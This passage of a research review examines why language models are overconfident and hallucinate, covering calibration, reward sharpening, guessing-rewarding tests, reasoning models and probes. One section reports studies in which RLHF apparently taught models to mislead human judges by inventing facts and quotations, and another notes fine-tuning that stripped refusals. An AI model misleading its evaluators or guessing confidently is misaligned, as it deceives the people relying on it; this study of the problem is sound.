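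Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's message than when it appeared in the user's. The difference was 18 points when the models gave a percentage, 27 points when they chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high", and 16 points when the researchers used the probability of the word "true". ECE was also 0.10 to 0.26 higher. Only one option can be correct, so a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total was 198% to 315% for answers in the assistant's message and 135% to 243% for answers in the user's.

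The effect is the opposite of sycophancy, which would make a model more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this effect an ownership bias and suggest that the model treats the fact that it gave an answer as evidence that the answer is right. They found the same pattern in GPT-5.2 and with open-ended questions. Their remedy is to copy the model's answer into a user's message before asking the model how confident it is.

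This bias could matter for long answers, because the model's earlier claims are part of its input as it generates new ones. But the test requires a chat format, so it has no direct equivalent for base models and can't show which stage of training produced the bias.

### How a reward sharpens probabilities

A reward can make a model overconfident even if the judge is always right. Suppose a model has two candidate answers to each of many similar questions, and the first is correct 60% of the time. The prediction loss is lowest when the model assigns the first candidate a probability of 60%. But the first candidate is right more often than the second, so the average reward is highest when the model always chooses it, which means assigning it a probability of 100%.

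The penalty for drifting away from the earlier model limits this effect without removing it. The best compromise between reward and penalty is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *r*(*y*) is the average reward for answer *y* and β is the strength of the penalty. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the two candidates earn 0.6 and 0.4 on average. With β = 0.1, the odds on the first candidate grow from 1.5 to 1.5 × *e*², or about 11. The model now gives it a probability of 92%, though it is still right only 60% of the time.

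In this example, the model still gives higher probabilities to better-supported answers, so rescaling could restore much of the calibration. This may be why Kumaran and colleagues could calibrate GPT-4o by dividing its scores by 4.1.

A second problem is bias in real judges. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often favour responses that express high confidence, whether or not they are correct. Rescaling can't fix this, because the bias affects the wording of the answer, which is all most users see.

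### Why a calibrated model still makes things up

A model doesn't have to be overconfident to state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model will make errors even if its training text contains none. Their proof turns the language model into a classifier:

1. Collect an even mix of true statements from the training distribution and randomly chosen false ones that are equally plausible.
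2. Label a statement "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and "error" otherwise.
3. Count how often these labels are wrong.

If no pattern distinguishes the true statements from the false ones, as with the birthdays of strangers, the labels will often be wrong. The model must then give substantial probability to false statements, and it will sometimes write them. The rate of errors in what it writes is at least

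$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err<sub>class</sub> is the share of wrong labels, |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and false responses to a question, and δ measures miscalibration. For a birthday there are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones. If 30% of the labels are wrong and δ is zero, at least 59% of the model's responses will be false.

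For facts with no pattern, the minimum error rate is close to the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, roughly 20% of the birthdays people ask about will be missing from it. A calibrated base model will answer those questions about as often as people do in the text it learned from, and almost every date it gives will be wrong.

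A model can avoid these errors by being miscalibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but its output doesn't resemble ordinary text, so δ is large. In its summary of the work, OpenAI rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, since models can abstain.

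People rarely write in published text that they don't know someone's birthday, so a model that declines to answer whenever it should has to depart from the text it learned from. An honest model may therefore have to lose some of its calibration to that text, which complicates the case against preference training.

#### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues then ask why later training hasn't removed the errors. They examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", which rewards guessing. The tenth, WildBench, may still score that response below a fair answer that contains a hallucination, so it can reward guessing too.

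They propose a penalty for wrong answers and instructions that state it. If the test should reward an answer only when the model is more than *t* confident, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows the expected score for answering. Declining always scores zero.

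| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (*t* = 50%) | Penalty of 3 (*t* = 75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The model should answer all three questions if there is no penalty, but only the last if the penalty is 3. Several school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties like this to discourage guessing.

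Tests can influence a model even if developers never train on them. According to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the work, accuracy scores help developers decide which models to keep. In its example, three popular chatbots were asked what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none declined to answer.

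Kalai and colleagues' argument explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A model could answer every question and still be perfectly calibrated if it gave its guesses a probability of 30% and got 30% of them right. The scoring rule rewards guessing regardless of the probability the model gives. Co-author Santosh Vempala nevertheless argued in a talk that treating "I don't know" like an error also destroys calibration. The paper also doesn't train any models to measure how much the tests contribute.

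### Does RLHF teach models to mislead people?

Preference training may even make models better at persuading people of falsehoods. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (ICLR 2025) reported that RLHF made models more convincing to human judges without making them more correct. The models wrote programs and answered questions about long stories, choosing between two options and arguing for their choice.

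In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll traced much of the effect to bugs in the code. The training program cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text, and the reward model didn't see the story at all. Since the language model couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, training could reward only arguments that sounded good. In their own runs of the original code, the model came to choose the same letter about 98% of the time. They suggest that it learned to make up facts and quotations to hide that it couldn't find the answer.

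They then gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. However, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text can't fully explain it.

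Fluri, Chandna and Carroll tested only one of the original paper's three setups and didn't repeat its study with human judges. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. The original researchers told them that judges with limited information were part of the design, although the paper doesn't mention this.

The flawed experiment resembles one real situation, in which the model lacks a fact and the judge doesn't check it. The corrected experiment suggests that RLHF improves accuracy when the model and the judge both have the information they need.

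### Evidence that later training can help

Some results point the other way, especially for stated confidence. In *Resisting Correction* (2026), Cataneo tested the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B on maths word problems. The ECE of stated confidence was 0.65 for the base model and 0.28 for the chat model. This result comes from one small model, and the chat model may simply have solved more of the problems, which would lower its ECE even if it judged its own answers no better.

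Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite on MMLU, where the ECE of stated percentages averaged 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the chat models in the chat format. But they asked about all four options in turn, including those the model would have rejected, so their results are weaker evidence of how a model rates the answers it chooses.

Preference training can also make models decline to answer more often, as Kirichenko and colleagues found for DPO in the Tülu 3 models. It can therefore make a model more cautious even as the model's probabilities become less accurate. If later fine-tuning reversed both changes, the probabilities would become more accurate, but the model would invent more answers.

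#### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer. Developers usually train them with SFT on examples of such reasoning, with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, or with both. This kind of reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of preferred ones. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared released reasoning models with related models that don't reason at length. The table shows accuracy on two sets of factual questions for some of them:

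| Reasoning model | Training for reasoning | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, then RL | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT, then RL | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL only | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL only | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT only | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
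| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | SFT only | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models with both training stages improved on both tests, while those with only one stage mostly got worse. Calibration followed the same pattern. Expected calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.12 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, but rose from about 0.11 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and from 0.11 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B, which had only supervised fine-tuning.

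Yao and colleagues count every wrong answer as a hallucination, which overstates how much the weaker models invent. Some failures were loops that never reached an answer, and repetitive reasoning appeared in 18% of DeepMath-Zero's errors on SimpleQA. The models also came from different developers and were trained on different data, so the number of training stages may not explain the difference.

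They also report that probes no longer tracked uncertainty in the weaker models, but those figures seem to contain an error. Nine of the ten probe accuracies are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores. One is 15.5%, which is far below chance for a yes/no probe, and reversing that probe's answers would give 84.5% accuracy.

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, looked at stated confidence instead, and followed one line of models through the stages. They started with the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B, then tested a version with SFT on reasoning and a further version with reinforcement learning:

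| Model | ECE, competition maths | ECE, SimpleQA | Factual questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.752 | 0.623 | 2,492 |
| After SFT on reasoning | 0.240 | 0.702 | 76 |
| After SFT and RL | 0.183 | 0.624 | 63 |

On maths, the models became both more accurate and better at judging whether their answers were correct, with AUROC rising from 0.70 to 0.81 and then 0.93. On factual questions, they almost stopped declining to answer. This change came with SFT on a stronger model's worked answers, before any reinforcement learning, which fits the guessing view well.

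The SimpleQA figures cover only the questions each model attempted. The reasoning models attempted many questions that the chat model avoided, which may explain some of the increase in ECE.

Better calibration scores can also be misleading. OpenAI's o3 had a calibration error of 34% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, compared with 83% for the earlier o1. But *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that replacing o3's stated confidence with random numbers gave an error of 36%. o3's confidence was spread more evenly, but there was little sign that it was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. On easy maths problems, o3 was underconfident, with an average stated confidence of 84% when 97% of its answers were right.

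### Label smoothing

One remedy changes the SFT loss. Normally the loss keeps falling as the model's probability for the given token approaches 100%. Label smoothing sets a slightly less certain target by mixing in a small share, ε, of equal probability for every token in the vocabulary. For one token of the answer, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LS}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log p(y) - \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\sum_{v=1}^{K}\log p(v)$$

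where *y* is the given token and *K* the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the given token has a probability of about 90%, and any further increase is penalised.

In the multilingual experiments described above, smoothing at this strength lowered Gemma 2 2B's ECE to about 0.044 with both datasets, slightly below the untuned model's. Llama 3.1 8B's ECE still rose, to 0.032 with one dataset and 0.038 with the other, but these increases were about a fifth and a third as large as under ordinary SFT. Accuracy on these questions changed by at most about half a point.

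Label smoothing doesn't help every model equally. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, saw a clear benefit for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but much less for the 3-billion and 1-billion versions. They argue that a small model with a large vocabulary is less able to become overconfident, so smoothing has less to correct.

Label smoothing also lowers the target probability of every training answer by the same amount, whether the answer is a birthday the model has learned or one it has never seen. It can therefore make a model less overconfident on average without teaching it which facts it lacks, and its answers may sound as sure as before.

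### Rewards for calibrated answers

The other remedy changes the reward. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. For each maths problem they picked a random threshold *t*, told the model about it, and applied the matching penalty for wrong answers. In early experiments, training failed to produce the honest behaviour that this rule rewards most. The threshold had little effect on the model's answers, and the model declined to answer too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

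They had more success asking the model to state its confidence, *p*, along with each answer. The reward is

$$R = 2p\,c - p^2$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 1.2*p* − *p*². Stating 60% earns 0.36, while stating 100% earns only 0.20, as does stating 20%. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right, and it can increase its reward further only by getting more answers right.

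They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small chat model, in this way on maths problems, then measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved when the model could decline its less confident answers. On a hard maths test, the gain was 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. On SimpleQA, which is unrelated to the training problems, the trained model's calibration error was similar to those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it got far fewer answers right. The maths result is more convincing, because a model with low accuracy can match their calibration error partly by stating low confidence throughout.

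They also trained a version to rate each step of a solution separately, using only the correctness of the final answer as feedback. The gain was smaller, at 0.183, but still well above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.019. A method like this could help with mixed answers, because it flags only the doubtful claims. So far the evidence comes from maths, where one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong, whereas a false date in a biography doesn't affect the claims around it.

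These results suggest that reinforcement learning does not inherently make models overconfident. It can train a model either to state guesses confidently or to express uncertainty, depending on which behavior is rewarded.

### Comparing how readily models guess

Test scores can also show how readily a model guesses. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The firm takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and reports a "hallucination rate", the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

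The rate measures a model's tendency to guess, not the share of its answers that are false, so it has to be read alongside accuracy. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gives 20 wrong answers and declines 20. Its rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 40 questions it did not get right, but only 25% of all its answers are wrong. A second model gets 20 right, gives 8 wrong answers and declines 72. Its rate is only 10%, but 29% of its answers are wrong.

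Even a large difference in rates between two companies' models doesn't show that preference training caused it. The leading companies don't release the base versions of their best models or say in detail how they rewarded wrong answers and refusals. A low rate could come from preference training, SFT examples of declining, reinforcement learning with a penalty for errors, or a mixture of these. The models also differ in size and training text, and each fails on a different set of questions.

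## Is the knowledge lost or only no longer expressed?

The five views differ on why a fine-tuned model gets someone's birthday wrong. The weights may no longer store the date, or they may still store it but the question no longer triggers its recall. Alternatively, the model may never have known the date, and the damage may be to the internal signal that it doesn't know, which once led it to decline to answer. That signal may have disappeared, or it may remain but no longer affect the answer.

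| View | What is damaged | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to guess | The link between the sense of knowing and the answer; for lost facts, the route | All stored facts |
| Interference from new facts | The stored facts or the route to them | The sense of knowing |
| Undone preference training | The sense of knowing or its link to the answer | All stored facts |
| A different speaker | The choice of which answer to give | Facts, routes and the sense of knowing |
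| Overconfidence from preference training | The sense of knowing or its link to the answer, before the user's fine-tuning began | All stored facts |

Interference is the only explanation in which facts may disappear from the weights, and in one version of it they remain there but the model can't retrieve them. Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of knowledge by accuracy, which can't distinguish erased facts from facts the model can't retrieve.

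### Facts that models store but don't state

A chat model can store a fact and still answer wrongly, even if nobody has fine-tuned it further. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much three chat models store in this way. For each of about 1,700 questions, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it had not come up. They then paired every right answer with every wrong one and calculated the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher:

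$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(a) > S(\tilde a)\big]$$

Here Ω is the set of pairs of a right answer *a* and a wrong answer *ã*. The score *S* can be external, such as the probability that the model gives the answer, or internal, from a probe trained on the model's activations for other questions.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 76%. Two of the six candidate answers were right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer had the higher probability in three of these pairs and the higher probe score in all eight.

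On average, *K* was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This limits the probe's practical use, because it can only select from answers the model produces. Choosing the sampled answer the probe ranked highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, but accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the correct answer.

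*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated storage from recall without looking at activations, so the method also works on models whose weights are not public. The study used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, the model was given the original passage, cut off just before the answer. The fact counted as stored if the model could either complete the passage or answer a question added at the end of it. It counted as known only if the model could also answer four questions without the passage. Two of these reversed the fact, asking, for example, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played its first gig.

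GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. When the models could think before answering, that share fell to 11–12%. With thinking, the models designed for it recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts that did not count as stored.

Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited ones. Of the facts it stored, it directly recalled 63.3% from the least-visited pages and 84.6% from the most-visited ones. If the model's ability to retrieve rare facts is already weak, slight damage from fine-tuning may be enough to stop it from recalling them.

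The definitions make the gap between storage and knowledge look larger, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on one of two tasks, but counts as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. But the reverse questions provide separate evidence of a recall problem. Most models did worse on them than on direct questions when they had to produce the answer, but no worse when they could choose it from a list.

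In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues used models whose reasoning can be switched on or off to investigate why thinking helps with questions that require no reasoning. In one test, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Extra computation alone brought out some facts, but over repeated attempts it never helped as much as real reasoning.

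Recalling related facts helped too. With reasoning off, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. It correctly named Birendra when given the list of earlier kings from its own reasoning, with any statement of the answer removed. Meaningless text of the same length did not help.

Invented facts in the reasoning made the final answer less reliable. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this difference arose because harder questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained among attempts at the same question.

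The main experiments in these three studies test finished models in different ways, and none compares a model before and after fine-tuning. They show that a model can store a fact and still answer wrongly, but not that fine-tuning causes this. *Inside-Out* notes that the facts that appeared lost in the 2024 fine-tuning experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues may not be fully forgotten, but it does not test this.

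### Facts that come back

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

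They then took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of training scored 96%. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's birthdays, so it must have kept those facts. Fine-tuning had mostly damaged the model's ability to retrieve the facts, and the loss of the facts themselves accounted for perhaps 4 percentage points of accuracy.

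A model can partly regain its recall of old facts without retraining on them. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, and then fine-tuned it on new people whose facts overlapped only with group B's. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered as training continued on the new people alone, and then slowly declined.

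They explain this with an associative memory similar to the one Kaplan and colleagues use. The key for each name *i* is

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where μ is a part that all names share, *e<sub>i</sub>* is specific to the name, and α sets how much they share. The specific parts are almost at right angles to each other, so any two keys overlap by about α. Group A's answers come from one half of the vocabulary, and the answers for group B and the new people come from the other half.

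1. At first, every new fact pushes the model towards the same half of the vocabulary. The activation *h* of each old fact therefore changes at the rate −αδ̄, where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts.
2. This rate is the same for every old fact, so their activations all move together. The shift favours the new answers over group A's, but the activations keep their positions relative to one another. Even at the lowest point, most of group A's facts still ranked their correct answer first within their own half of the vocabulary.
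3. The network rescales each activation to a fixed length, so a large shared shift drowns out the part that is specific to each name. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift makes their answers worse too, and training reverses it. Group A's facts become readable again.
4. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact build up, and these cause the slow decline that doesn't reverse.

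Recall in this simplified memory never returned without the rescaling step. Palit and colleagues also report that removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts in a pretrained language model.

When the new facts overlapped with both groups, recall of both declined slowly and steadily and did not recover. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments look more like this case, because their new facts were of the same kinds as the old ones and accuracy fell gradually as the model learned them. Much of the loss they measured may therefore be permanent, although the recovery Dang and colleagues saw suggests that some of the loss in experiments like these is only a loss of access.

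### Why probes and plots can disagree

The evidence on the model's sense of whether it knows an answer seems to conflict. After fine-tuning, Shi and colleagues could still find a separation using probes, but that separation disappeared from Shen and colleagues' plots. Both results can be correct because the two methods detect different things.

Each activation in a model of this size is a list of several thousand numbers, and a flat plot can show only two directions through them. Shen and colleagues chose those two by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most. They used only the activations from their 187 questions about things that don't exist, all of which are unanswerable, so the axes reflect the main ways unanswerable questions differ from each other. A probe instead learns, from labelled examples of answerable and unanswerable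 questions, which combination of the numbers best separates the two.

Suppose each activation consisted of only three numbers. The first two depend on a question's subject and wording and vary by about 10 from one question to the next. The third is close to 1 for answerable questions and close to −1 for unanswerable ones. A plot made with principal component analysis would show the first two numbers, so the answerable and unanswerable questions would overlap, even though a probe that read the third number would classify every question correctly.

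The plots show a real change. The untuned model's activations formed separate groups, but after fine-tuning, the distinction between those groups no longer matched the largest differences between activations. Shen and colleagues plot the other layers too, but their main plots cover only the last token at the final layer.

The two studies also used different questions. Shi and colleagues' probes separated questions with false premises from answerable ones, which a model can often do from general knowledge. Shen and colleagues compared questions about invented authors, which the model had never seen, with questions about well-known facts and the contracts used for training. A model could still detect false premises after it had lost the ability to tell which names it had facts about. The damage may have differed too, because Shen and colleagues' model had stopped abstaining altogether and Shi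 and colleagues' had not.

Shi and colleagues trained probes on the untuned model, and these still worked on the tuned model, so the original signal had survived, at least for false premises. Probes trained on the tuned model would have been weaker evidence, because they might have found a new signal that happened to separate the same questions.

### Why a readable signal may not be one the model uses

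A probe shows what information researchers can read from a model's activations. It might detect whether a question has more than ten words, but that would not mean the model uses the question's length to decide whether to answer it.

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined why probes on a model's activations disagree with the model's answers. They tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions with two options, one right and one wrong. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. On science questions, the probe on GPT-J was 88.6% accurate, while GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate.

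Some researchers had interpreted such gaps as a kind of lying, in which the model represents the truth internally but outputs something else. That would require many cases in which the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues found few such cases on two of the three datasets. They found more on the third, but the probe also made more errors there.

Most disagreements arose because the model or the probe was uncertain. Often the model was confidently wrong while the probe was nearly undecided, so the probe's advantage was better calibration. In other cases, the probe did better on some questions and the model on others. A weighted average of the two reached 90.5% on the science questions, which suggests that each used information the other missed.

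The probes also had the advantage of training on labelled examples. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on questions with correct answers, the model's own answers scored 6.9 and 4.0 points higher than the probe's on two of the sets and 1.7 points lower on the third. They used only one prompt format per experiment, and a different one might have changed the pattern of disagreements.

Therefore, when a fine-tuned model makes up an answer to a question that a probe marks as unanswerable, it is not necessarily overriding a clear internal signal. The signal the probe reads may be weak, or may never have influenced whether the model declined to answer. A better test is to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Shi and colleagues came close to this test when they restored selected neurons, but this changed the weights in general instead of only the signal that the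 probes had read.

The gap between what can be read from a model's internal states and what the model does also appears outside factual questions. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, found that models fine-tuned on harmless data still distinguished harmful requests internally, even when they refused fewer of them.

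### What fast relearning can show

Zheng and colleagues' recovery test is much stronger evidence than the quick return of abstention in Shi and colleagues' model, because the retraining data could not have taught Zheng's model the facts it was tested on. Abstention is a general habit that carries over to new questions, so testing it on questions outside the retraining data doesn't show whether the habit survived fine-tuning or the model learned it again during retraining.

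Zheng and colleagues' own experiment on safety has the same weakness. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant, and its score for refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten examples of refusals then brought the score back to about 99%. This second round of training may have restored the model's original refusal behavior, but it could also have taught the model a simple new way of refusing.

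Learning *when* to decline is harder, because the model needs some signal of which questions it can't answer. If a few retraining steps made a model decline those questions and still answer the rest, across many unfamiliar subjects, that would be good evidence that the signal had survived fine-tuning. On false-premise questions, Shi and colleagues' retrained model declined more often but was no better at distinguishing which questions to decline.

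## Why true and invented claims appear in the same answer

A biography can contain 30 or more claims. A fine-tuned model may recall some of the facts it needs, have lost others and never have learned the rest. Almost any model with incomplete knowledge can therefore be expected to mix true and invented claims. But incomplete knowledge alone does not explain why the model adds claims it has no basis for instead of stopping after the ones it can recall.

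### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the standard way of measuring the mixture. They split an answer into short statements that each contain one piece of information, then check every statement against a source such as Wikipedia. The score of an answer *y* is the share of its claims that the source supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}\big[a \text{ is supported}\big]$$

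Here *A<sub>y</sub>* is the list of claims in the answer. A model's FActScore is the average over all the prompts it doesn't decline.

Human checkers found support for 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies, and this share fell from 80% to 16% as the people described became more obscure. The sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences combined supported and unsupported claims, so scoring whole sentences would hide much of the mixture.

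The score weights every claim equally and doesn't penalize omissions, so a model can raise its score by writing less. Counts of true and false claims are more informative than the percentage alone.

The source used for checking also affects which claims are marked as supported. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marks this claim as unsupported because Flaherty's Wikipedia page doesn't mention the director. The automated version of FActScore agreed on only 70% of claims with human judges who could search the whole internet. SAFE, a later method that runs several Google searches per claim, agreed with them on 84%. Zhao and colleagues' own method, BAFE, tries Wikipedia first and then Google, and agreed on 89%. *OpenFActScore*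 (2025), an open-source successor to FActScore, keeps the original two steps of splitting an answer into claims and checking each one.

### How often a long answer is entirely true

If each claim has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, about 35% of ten-claim answers (0.9¹⁰) will be entirely true. The other 65% will contain at least one false claim, although the average across all answers is only one. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 claims, and at that length only 2.5% of answers would be entirely true. For 90% of ten-claim answers to be entirely true, each claim would need a 99% chance of being true.

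Claims in real answers are not independent of each other. Suppose half the questions are about famous people, for whom the model gets every claim right, and half are about obscure people, for whom it gets 80% right. The average is still 90%, but now 55% of ten-claim answers are entirely true (all the answers about famous people and 11% of the others). Fewer answers are mixed, but those that are contain more errors on average.

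### Familiar facts first, rare details later

Min and colleagues tested three systems and found that all of them made less accurate claims towards the end of a biography. They suggest this happens because biographies usually open with facts such as nationality and profession, which appear often in training text, and because an early error can lead to later ones.

Accuracy declines most steeply over an answer in models that start out accurate. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) estimated error rates at the beginning and end of answers from 11 open-weight models. In biographies by Qwen3-0.6B, about 97% of claims were false from the start. Qwen3-32B began with about 14% false, and the rate more than tripled by the end. Part of this difference arises because the small model's error rate could hardly rise. The larger model's answers are more likely to mislead, because a reader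 who checks the first few claims will find most of them correct.

Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to test three possible causes of the decline. They first confirmed that longer biographies were less accurate, with 94.5% of claims supported at 100 words and 90.5% at 500. When GPT-4o wrote 200 words about someone's career, accuracy stayed near 92.5% whether the preceding section on their early life was short or long, so the amount of preceding text was not the cause.

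The amount the model had to write about one topic mattered more. GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on a single topic, such as early life, or 200 words on each of two topics. Zhao and colleagues combined the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics at the same total length. Splitting the words between two topics raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. They conclude that the model runs out of facts it can reliably recall and fills the remaining space with less certain ones.

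One of their examples doesn't fit this explanation perfectly. In a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o said his term as a chief justice began in February 2010. In the 200-word version, it wrongly put the appointment in 2009. The model could evidently produce a better date, so missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the error in the longer answer.

### How one error leads to another

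An early error can also make the model write false claims that it would otherwise reject. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes/no questions that are hard to answer without several steps of reasoning. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified that answer. For example, GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 was not prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745. When the researchers asked about such false justifications in a new conversation, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

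They chose these questions to make the model commit to an answer early, so the results don't show how common snowballing is in ordinary answers. In biographies, some claims depend directly on earlier ones. If a model credits an actor with the wrong film, the name of that film's director may be accurate but irrelevant to the actor. About 14% of InstructGPT's claims in the FActScore study were irrelevant to the person, nearly always because they depended on an earlier unsupported claim.

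Zhao and colleagues looked for wider effects by changing a fact in the first sentence of each biography and letting GPT-4o continue. They might move Harrison Ford's birth date by a year and a day. The second sentence became only 0.5 points less accurate, and the text after the first sentence was slightly more accurate overall. Changing someone's profession would be a harder test, because little else in a biography follows from an exact birth date.

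They also found a correlation of about 0.1 between an error in one claim and an error in the next, which they call weak. Chakrabarti reports a stronger effect. In Qwen3-8B, roughly 50% of claims that followed a false claim were false, compared with 29% of those that followed a true one, a ratio of 1.71. For the smallest model, the ratio was 1.08.

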